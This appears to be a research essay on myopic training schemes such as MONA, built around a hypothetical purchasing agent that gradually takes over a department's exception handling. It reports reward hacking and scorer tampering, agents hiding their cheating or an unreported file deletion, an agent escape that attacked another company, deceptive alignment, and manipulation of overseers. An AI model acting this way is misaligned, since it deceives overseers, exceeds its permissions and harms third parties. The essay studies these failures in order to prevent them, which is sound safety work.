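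The learners used a policy gradient method with a discount factor of 0, and on their own they almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often cooperated. Selection depended only on the reward from the last step before each comparison, but that reward included the benefit of cooperating on the previous step.

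A second test gave similar results without any actions or rewards in the usual sense. A learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for each was 0. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use this strategy, but selection among many learners often produced ones that did.

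Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each inherits the state another left behind. If a learner that always cooperates and one that always defects each stay in their own copy, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the defector −0.5, so selection favours the cooperator. If they trade places after every step, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector 0.5, so selection favours the defector.

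With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Every ten steps, selection favoured the learners in a population of 20 that best predicted clicks.

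Over 20 trials, selection improved accuracy faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, selection led to more drift even at the same level of accuracy, so better predictions don't fully explain the extra drift. Below 60%, selection led to less drift. The experiment shows that selection can make drift worse while the learners themselves stay short-sighted. It can't show how common the problem is in real products, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation.

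For the company, context swapping would mean moving each version to another branch before it could benefit from its own takeover. This works only if the branches are separate, because a version could still benefit from its influence over suppliers and managers that the branches share.

Selecting one version out of 16 provides at most four bits of information about what leads to good results, which is very little to build an intricate takeover from. But it is enough to preserve a simple habit that arose by chance, and later rounds of selection can add to that habit. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would go through about 1,750 rounds a year.

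Farquhar and colleagues avoided most of this pressure by choosing training settings under which both methods worked, without tuning them to maximize any particular measure. A commercial developer would be much more tempted to tune for results. The safest alternative is to choose versions by the same advance judgments that train them. If the developer must use results, it could reject only the clearly bad versions. In the example, discarding the worse half of a large set of versions would raise the share with the takeover habit from 5% to 10%, whereas a developer that kept only the best version would almost certainly end up with one that has the habit.

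### Changes that training doesn't reward

Removing an incentive doesn't rule out side effects. Krueger and colleagues point out that it also doesn't create an incentive to keep things as they are. They often prefer having no such incentive, because a system that tried to preserve people's preferences might stop them from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

We can test whether training rewards an effect by asking how much credit the same action would get if the effect were blocked. Under ordinary RL, B's return would halve if the staff's other routes stayed open, so half of B's credit comes from closing them. Myopic training would give B the same credit either way, as long as the overseer didn't count the influence in her forecast.

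Even so, the staff's dependence on the agent can grow through sensible decisions. Suppose everyone agrees that the agent should take over the exceptions during a busy month. Training rewards the agent for handling them well, and the staff gradually forget how to do it themselves. A year later the agent is better at exceptions than anyone in the department, so the head of purchasing is right to approve when it takes on another one. Her forecasts are accurate at every step, but she might never have agreed to the final arrangement if someone had proposed it at the start.

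Her standards can also shift. Suppose she rejects any large transfer of authority but accepts one that gives the agent 10% of the decisions the staff still make. After seven such transfers, the staff make only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the decisions they started with. By then, closing the last email address for exceptions may look like routine cleanup. She would catch this if she compared each proposal with the original division of work instead of last month's.

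Once the overseer's standards have softened, training reinforces later transfers because she now approves of them, but the action that first softened her standards gets none of that reward. Ordinary RL would train the agent to find whatever softens them most. MONA removes that incentive, so the drift should be slower and less well aimed, but over several years it can still take the company far from its original standards. Decoupled approval doesn't correct this drift either.

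Depending on the algorithm, training can reinforce an action for its effect on later steps even when the objective counts only immediate reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no selection. This learner averages the past rewards for each action but can't see what it did on the previous step. Because it tends to repeat itself, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection, even though defecting would earn more whichever action came before.

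A discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour if the algorithm confuses an action's effect with the situation that earlier actions created. Decoupled Q-learning needed its correction for a similar reason. In 10 of 30 runs by Krueger and colleagues, the learner kept cooperating most of the time. They had to choose special starting conditions for this, and without those conditions it always learned to defect.

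### The dispute over short-sighted thinking

Everything so far concerns what training and selection reinforce. How the trained agent thinks is a separate question, which researchers discussed publicly at length in 2020. Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with him for different reasons.

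Ngo's first argument is mathematical. For any approval signal M, there is a reward signal R that makes the same actions optimal under ordinary RL:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the last term is the highest approval available there. Suppose the best score on the purchasing agent's second step is 1 after routine work (A), 2 after B and 1.5 after C. At a discount factor of 0.9, the equivalent rewards for the first step are:

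| First step | Approval | Best approval on the next step | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine work | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B: take over exceptions | 0 | 2 | −1.80 |
| C: clean the database | 1.22 | 1.5 | −0.13 |

If the designers convert the later approvals the same way, ordinary RL adds back 0.9 times the best value on the next step. The values are again 1, 0 and 1.22, so the agent chooses C.

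The algebra is correct, but the reward of −1.80 for B exactly offsets the later reward that B makes available, so the designers can set it only if they know how large that later reward is. With approval, the head of purchasing only has to see no merit in B. Shah added that the conversion wastes effort, because the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and the agent then has to work it out again. Ngo himself noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process, which is the case that matters most here.

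His second argument, which Byrnes later made about Karnofsky's proposal, is that myopic training doesn't produce myopic thinking, because thinking ahead helps an agent predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. Shah agreed, and said he didn't regard short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of myopic training. A MONA agent may therefore understand that B would bring in more orders.

Shah thinks the main benefit of approval is that small errors in it are less likely than small errors in reward to give the agent a reason to do something catastrophic. A simple reward, such as a point for every berry collected, makes almost any kind of power useful to the agent. But an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to collect berries would disapprove.

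Ngo replied that an overseer who wants a useful agent will have to judge actions by their predicted consequences, and will then approve of gaining power because power helps. If she can recognize the kinds of power she doesn't want, she could penalize them just as well under ordinary RL. Shah thought people often judge actions in other ways. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, without first adding up the consequences.

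The purchasing example supports Shah on one point. A myopic agent learns B only if the overseer supports it, whereas ordinary RL favours B over C unless she notices the problem and penalises B by more than 1.22. The same ability to spot bad actions therefore protects her more when the agent is myopic.

Shah's argument is weaker when the overseer's errors have a common cause. If she believes that one contact point is always more efficient, she will overrate every step towards B, and cutting off later rewards won't help. Another participant in the discussion argued similarly that independent errors in AI-assisted overseers' answers may do little harm, but that a wrong conclusion about what people value could distort many judgments at once.

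Ngo also argued that an overseer might be manipulated by her own forecast. His example is an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, including any pro-AI propaganda the agent plans to put in it. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may persuade her, and she then rewards the paragraph that leads to it.

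This seems unlikely for C, because she can see that clean records help without predicting every email the agent will send. It is more plausible for long engineering projects, such as Ngo's example of a rocket, where the overseer would have to predict months ahead which bolts the design will need. He doubted that a forecast could be detailed enough for that and still too vague to include the manipulation. His objection is therefore stronger when the agent's work is harder to foresee.

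Shah initially suggested that the overseer could watch the whole episode before scoring each action. Ngo objected that the agent could then spend several steps setting up a misleading result and be rewarded for each one. MONA, a 2025 paper with Shah as senior author, ruled out scoring with that kind of hindsight.

Hubinger cared more about how the agent thinks than about how developers train it. He hoped myopic thinking would prevent *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to serve aims it will pursue later. He favoured training a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of the model. The training score measures how closely the model's answer matches the person's, so nobody judges the answer by its consequences and the model gains nothing by manipulating a judge. Counterfactual oracles work on a similar principle.

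Ngo accepted that this might avoid his manipulation argument, but he didn't expect such models to compete with other methods. He also asked what would make a model imitate the person instead of adopting the person's goals. The two can look identical in training. If auditors told the head of purchasing to stop cleaning the database, she would stop, and so would a model that imitates her, but a model that had come to want clean records might carry on. Neither myopic rewards nor imitation training guarantees that the model will imitate the person rather than adopt her goals, and nobody in the discussion offered a way to ensure this.

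### What models carry over from earlier training

Most agents will have had a lot of other training before anyone applies MONA. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", that character may lead it to pursue hacks that the later training doesn't encourage. Their gridworld agent did unlearn its habit of blocking the camera, but that habit reduced its approval in every episode. Byrnes pointed out that a long-term aim doesn't reduce approval until it leads to an action the overseer dislikes.

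In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned reward hacking while training on programming tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems with three loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could fail it.

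In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. The most misaligned runs had overall misalignment scores between 4.0% and 6.4%. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 artificial documents. Only the two Olmo models learned to use the loopholes in this version, with overall misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test, Frame Colleague, on which one run reached 65%.

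The comparison runs make the cause less certain. The smaller Olmo model also became somewhat more misaligned when trained without loopholes, and the documents alone raised the larger model's misalignment score before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the hacking was consistent but the broader misalignment was not. They suspect that models can simply memorize three loopholes, and that a wider variety might teach a more general tendency to seek reward.

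They also found early signs that a common training penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, led models to hack while reasoning as though they were solving the problem honestly. If that result holds up, an overseer who reads the agent's reasoning may not find any intent to hack.

Behavioural tests can also miss changes inside a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. This version scored 0% on the main misalignment test, as did a version trained without hacks, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the version that had learned to hack.

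Evidence from capable agents suggests a narrower problem than hidden long-term aims. In 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It found that the models pursued their assigned task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, but it found no sign of goals beyond the task. The biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it directly, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

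This is mildly reassuring about secret plans but less so about influence, because an agent that will do almost anything to complete this month's orders might take over the exceptions for that reason alone. The pre-release tests also hadn't revealed how severe the problem was, so a company can't assume it knows its starting model's traits.

MONA might even add to these traits. A model can exploit the loopholes in the programming study within a single reply, so myopic training would reinforce these hacks if the overseer missed them. If learning such hacks does make a model behave badly elsewhere, single-step hacking could lead to multi-step misbehaviour that nobody rewarded. None of these studies tested myopic training. A useful experiment would be to take models that have already learned to hack, train them with MONA on unrelated multi-step work, and measure whether the broader misbehaviour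 fades.

### Which routes remain open

The table assumes that the company uses MONA, with steps short enough for the overseer to judge.

| Route | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes later reward back to an earlier action | Closed by design | Each reward trains only its own step |
| The overseer sees how things turned out before scoring | Closed under conditions | She sees at most the action's immediate result |
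| Past results shape the overseer's forecasts, pay or training | Closed under conditions | She credits only gains she can explain and endorse, and the company doesn't reward or correct her by the agent's results |
| Developers choose versions, prompts or settings by results | Closed under conditions | They choose by advance judgments; rejecting only bad results reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it |
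| The overseer's standards drift, and training then reinforces what she has come to accept | Closed under conditions | Someone compares the agent's total authority with a fixed starting point |
| An approved action makes people dependent as a side effect | Open | Training doesn't reward the dependence, but doesn't prevent it either |
| Earlier training or a learned character supplies long-term aims | Open | Approval corrects an aim only when it leads to an action the overseer marks down |
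| Single-step hacks teach the agent to misbehave more widely | Open | The evidence is mixed, and nobody appears to have tested it under MONA |

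## What the schemes cost in capability

A MONA agent usually earns less observed reward than an ordinary RL agent, because only ordinary RL maximizes the total. Some of this difference is no loss. In the loan experiment, for example, the ordinary RL agent earned extra reward by using the applicant's nationality. The real drawbacks are the good strategies that the agent never learns, the mistakes in the overseer's approval, and the expense of judging every step.

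### What perfect approval could achieve

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well a MONA agent can do. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from situation s. An optimal agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

r(s, a) + γ × E[V*(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation. A MONA agent maximizes r(s, a) plus the overseer's approval. If the approval always equals γ × E[V*(s′)], the two expressions are the same, so the MONA agent acts optimally in every situation. This is Theorem C.3.

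"Optimal" here means optimal for the environment's reward, which may not be what the designers want. The purchasing agent's highest return, 4.88, comes from taking over the exceptions (B), so an overseer whose approval was perfect in this sense would teach it to do that. The theorem shows that myopic training doesn't by itself limit what an agent can achieve. Both the limits and the protection against strategies like B come from the overseer's approval.

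Theorem C.4 needs only an expert, who may be far from optimal. The approval for an action is now the return that would follow if the expert took over afterwards. Let V_π(s) be the expert's own expected return from situation s. The expert's usual action is one of the agent's options, so the agent's choice must score at least V_π(s). The same holds at the next step and every later one, so replacing the expert's choices with the agent's, one step at a time, never lowers the return:

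V_π(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γE[V_π(s′)] ≤ r(s, a) + γE[r(s′, a′) + γV_π(s″)] ≤ … ≤ V_MONA(s)

An agent that imitates an expert perfectly can only equal the expert, whereas an agent trained with MONA can do better. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as one step of improvement over the expert and imitation as zero steps.

Approving one step at a time may miss a plan whose first step is useful only if the right steps follow. Suppose the purchasing agent could label every supplier with product codes, which earns nothing now, and then use the codes to combine orders, which earns 2.5 on each of the next three steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the whole plan is worth 6.10, compared with 3.44 for routine work. But the head of purchasing would still place orders one at a time after the labels were added, so she would value adding them at only 2.44. Because this is less than the value of routine work,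 the agent does routine work and never adds the labels.

The designers could then recalculate the approval, assuming the improved agent takes over instead of her. That agent would combine orders wherever it found codes, so the new approval would favour adding codes. Repeating this until nothing changes is *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that finds the optimal policy, so it would find B as well.

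### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a move like this would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because a human overseer could not have predicted its advantage.

Neither theorem avoids this problem. Theorem C.3 requires approval that already reflects the best possible play, and under Theorem C.4 an expert who took over without understanding the move might waste its advantage. A predictor trained on the results of many games might have recognized the move's value, but approval based on its forecasts would depend on those results.

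AlphaGo could safely learn Move 37 from game outcomes because the rules of Go define winning exactly. With an imperfect reward, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery, or the agent may have reached an unfamiliar situation where the score is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect people to be able to tell these cases apart in general.

Whether to give up such surprising strategies depends on how often they are harmful and how much harm they do. If a good one brings 1 unit of benefit and a bad one does 10 units of harm, learning them from outcomes does more good than harm on average only when fewer than 1 in 11 are bad. If a bad one does 1,000 units of harm, the share must be below 1 in 1,001.

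### Mistakes in approval

An overseer can also misjudge actions that she can understand. When the head of purchasing underestimated the benefit of cleaning the supplier database (C), the agent did routine work instead and lost 0.22 of its possible return. More careful judgment would fix this error, but it would not help her evaluate a strategy she cannot understand.

Small forecasting errors can add up over a long task. If each forecast is within ε of the action's true future value, the best action may look ε worse than it is and another may look ε better, so the agent's choice can be up to 2ε worse than the best one. Over T steps, the total loss can reach 2εT, or 10 for a 50-step task with errors of up to 0.1. This is the worst case, since an error causes no loss unless it changes which action is ranked highest.

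The experiments give little idea of how much capability the schemes typically lose. The decoupled policy gradient agent in REALab earned only about 7% less than ordinary RL on uncorrupted reward, but its approval came from a network that had already learned the task. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent completed the task in only 11.9% of episodes, though it had very little training.

### The price of a million judgments

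Suppose the purchasing agent takes a million steps during training and the company wants a judgment of each. The calculation below assumes that:

- a person costs $50 an hour;
- an AI judge reads 5,000 tokens about each step and writes 500 tokens of reasoning;
- a small model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and a large model costs five times as much;
- in a debate, three large models read 5,000 tokens each and write 10,000 between them.

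These are round figures for illustration, and the totals change in proportion to them.

| Who judges | Total work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person, 30 seconds per step | 8,333 hours | $417,000 |
| A person, 10 minutes per step | 166,667 hours | $8.3 million |
| A small model | 5.5 billion tokens | $7,500 |
| A large model | 5.5 billion tokens | $37,500 |
| Three large models in a debate | 25 billion tokens | $325,000 |
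| A large model, with a person reviewing 1% of steps for 10 minutes each | 5.5 billion tokens and 1,667 hours | $121,000 |

Token prices change quickly, so it is more useful to compare the cost of judging with the agent's own running costs. If the agent is also a large model and reads and writes as much per step as its judge, a single judge doubles the cost of running the models during training. A debate adds nearly nine times the agent's cost. The company stops paying for judgments when training ends.

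Judging outcomes can be much cheaper than judging every step. If each task takes 50 steps, a million steps make up 20,000 tasks, and a program that can check the results may do so for almost nothing. The savings shrink when only a person can judge the results. At ten minutes per task, human review costs $167,000, which is less than having a person look quickly at every step but more than four times the cost of the large AI judge.

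Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions on nearly this scale. But a MONA agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so labels collected at the start may not cover what it does later. The company would need to keep buying judgments throughout training, or keep updating a model that imitates them.

The most careful forms of approval are affordable only for a few decisions. If evaluating each step took a $1,000 research project, evaluating a million steps would cost $1 billion.

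### Why developers reward checkable results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much a developer can gain from checking only results. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Simple rules scored each answer for correctness and format, but not for how the model reasoned, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that problem.

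On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a majority vote over many answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. DeepSeek had suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, the same concern that Move 37 raises.

The training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If a person had spent ten minutes on each answer, the work would have taken about 890,000 hours and cost $44 million at $50 an hour. Labelling every step would have cost more.

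DeepSeek did not use neural reward models on reasoning problems, whether to score outcomes or steps, because it found that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's early attempt at process reward models was unsuccessful. DeepSeek found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and concluded that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

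These are good reasons not to score each line of a solution with a trained model, but they aren't evidence against MONA's short horizon. Each answer from R1-Zero was a single action with a single reward, so there was no later reward to cut off. A MONA overseer could have used the same rules, since checking an answer doesn't require waiting to see its effects in the world.

The evidence about trained judges counts against MONA. DeepSeek trained the later R1 model on general tasks using reward models based on preferences, because simple rules couldn't score the answers. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates, since more training with them could lead to reward hacking. An overseer model under MONA would probably face similar pressure and would have to score every step.

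Formally checked mathematics is an even better case for outcome rewards. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an unexpected proof is as good as an expected one. The model also earns no extra reward by making people depend on it. It could still exploit a bug in the checker or a badly stated theorem, but researchers can look for both. Using MONA here could prevent discoveries while adding very little protection.

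For vague tasks, the trade-off favors approval over outcome rewards. A purchasing department wants reliable suppliers, fair treatment of staff and the ability to manage without its AI agent, and a count of completed orders measures none of these. Some of the highest-scoring strategies will sacrifice whatever the count leaves out. The company also has less to gain from a purchasing strategy that no one understands than a mathematician has from a surprising proof.

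### Step rewards for agents on long tasks

Even when a program can check the result, it is hard to tell from one score which of many actions deserves the credit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, explains that the signal per step gets sparser and noisier as tasks get longer. This has made step-level rewards and credit assignment the central technical problem in training such agents. Model size also matters, since smaller models benefit from rewards introduced in stages and from extra exploration, while larger ones learn faster with simpler rewards given often.

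Several 2026 methods report gains from adding step rewards. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which combining step scores with outcome rewards consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that used graphical interfaces, played text games and wrote code. *OpenClaw-RL* adopts the same reward for each step:

final outcome + average of the judge's scores for the step

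The judge sees the action and the situation immediately after it, which MONA would allow, but every step's reward also includes the final outcome. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the purchasing agent reaches its weekly target every time after taking over the exceptions and three times in four after cleaning the database. If success adds 1 to the reward, the judge has to score cleaning 0.25 higher than the takeover for the two to earn the same reward on average.

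*AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's *attention* instead of a judge to trace which steps mattered most for the final response. Attention measures which earlier text the model draws on as it writes. In ScienceWorld, a text-based world of science tasks, this improved results at every checkpoint and reduced interactions with the environment by 29.9%. However, the method rewards or penalizes the selected steps according to the end result, so if the takeover contributed to a good week, it would reinforce the takeover more precisely than ordinary RL does.

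*ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and uses changes in progress to credit both individual turns and whole attempts. The per-turn credit is close to what MONA allows if it depends only on that turn's immediate result. But it would reward cleaning the database only if a check covered the state of the records, and the whole-attempt credit still rewards the takeover.

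These results suggest that frequent feedback could make up for some of the capability lost under MONA, since MONA also scores every step. They don't show how much, because all three methods keep some reward for results. A direct test would use the same judge and ordinary long tasks to compare three agents: one trained on outcomes, one on outcomes and step scores, and one myopically on step scores alone. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The MONA experiments used tasks chosen to contain a hack, so they can't show what a developer would lose on tasks without one.

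### When MONA is worth using

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time. Those systems were weak and did low-stakes work, so developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. The team recommended better monitoring first. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes developers trying to detect and prevent reward hacking while they train models to write code.

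Patching depends on four assumptions:

- the overseer can tell that something went wrong;
- the designers can fix it without breaking the agent;
- they can switch the agent off and replace it;
- they can do all this before serious damage occurs.

Farquhar and colleagues expect these to become less reliable as agents become more capable, especially if agents can copy themselves.

In 2025 they also allowed for exceptions, saying a developer might need MONA for a safety property where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the monitor can't catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. Based on the loan experiment, they advised against full-horizon RL whenever a monitor's score is part of the reward, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

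### How often agents cheat in 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range of results:

| Models | Runs with cheating |
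|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

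For many models, cheating is no longer rare when a test gives them the opportunity. But the low rates among the top-ranked models suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating that tests detect. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than Claude Opus 5, though the tracker doesn't show what Anthropic changed.

The rates are much weaker evidence about multi-step hacking. A run counts as cheating whether the agent took one bad action, such as deleting another team's file, or several that worked together. The rates also don't show whether the agent learned to cheat from later rewards during training. The cheating in Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% of runs could all be single-step hacks, which MONA wouldn't prevent. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% doesn't rule out slow gains in influence that no scenario was designed to detect.

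Planted loopholes have the same limitation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into programming and command-line tasks so that a program can identify cheating reliably, without relying on a fallible judge. But it can't reveal hacks that nobody planted.

Simple fixes for visible cheating have had mixed success. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, so the average pass rate was 41.5% but the true success rate was only 26.1%. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

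The cheating also changed form, from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles the evasion that Farquhar and colleagues fear, but a change in instructions caused it, not training against a monitor. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions meant to prevent it.

Patching is harder if the agent won't report what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

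An incident in July 2026 looks more like multi-step hacking. As Faisal describes it, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Escaping presumably earned them nothing by itself and was useful only for what it let them do next.

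This is evidence that capable agents can pursue long strategies to cheat on a test. It doesn't show that ordinary RL rewarded the early steps of such a strategy, so we can't tell whether MONA would have prevented it. But the attack reached another company before anyone could patch the agents, which weakens the fourth assumption.

The 2025 advice still makes sense for mathematics and for code with thorough tests. It looks increasingly out of date for agents that hold permissions, deal with people and stay deployed for months, because their hacks can do more damage and are harder to reverse. The Gray Swan figures are a reason to test MONA on such agents now. An experiment would have to separate single-step from multi-step hacks to show how much cheating MONA would remove.

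### Adoption by developers

No developer, including Google DeepMind, appears to have reported using MONA to train a product. Developers do use parts of it, such as human feedback on single replies and step scores from AI judges, but usually without MONA's rule against rewarding a step for its later results. When asked in 2025 why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it worked, Shah declined to speculate, but doubted that AI companies were close to using every idea that would help them.

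The way developers compare agents may partly explain this. In Test-driven Development, the MONA agent wrote better programs but received a lower observed reward. A developer who compared the agents only by observed reward would have chosen the other agent, which wrote ten copies of one test.

A company could also apply the method to only part of an agent's work. It could use outcome rewards for ordinary purchasing, but require advance approval for any action that changes permissions or removes an alternative, and prevent later rewards from flowing back across that action. If 1,000 of the million steps needed approval, a person could spend ten minutes reviewing each for about $8,300 in total. This would catch an open takeover of the exceptions, but not one carried out through a long series of ordinary-looking orders and emails.
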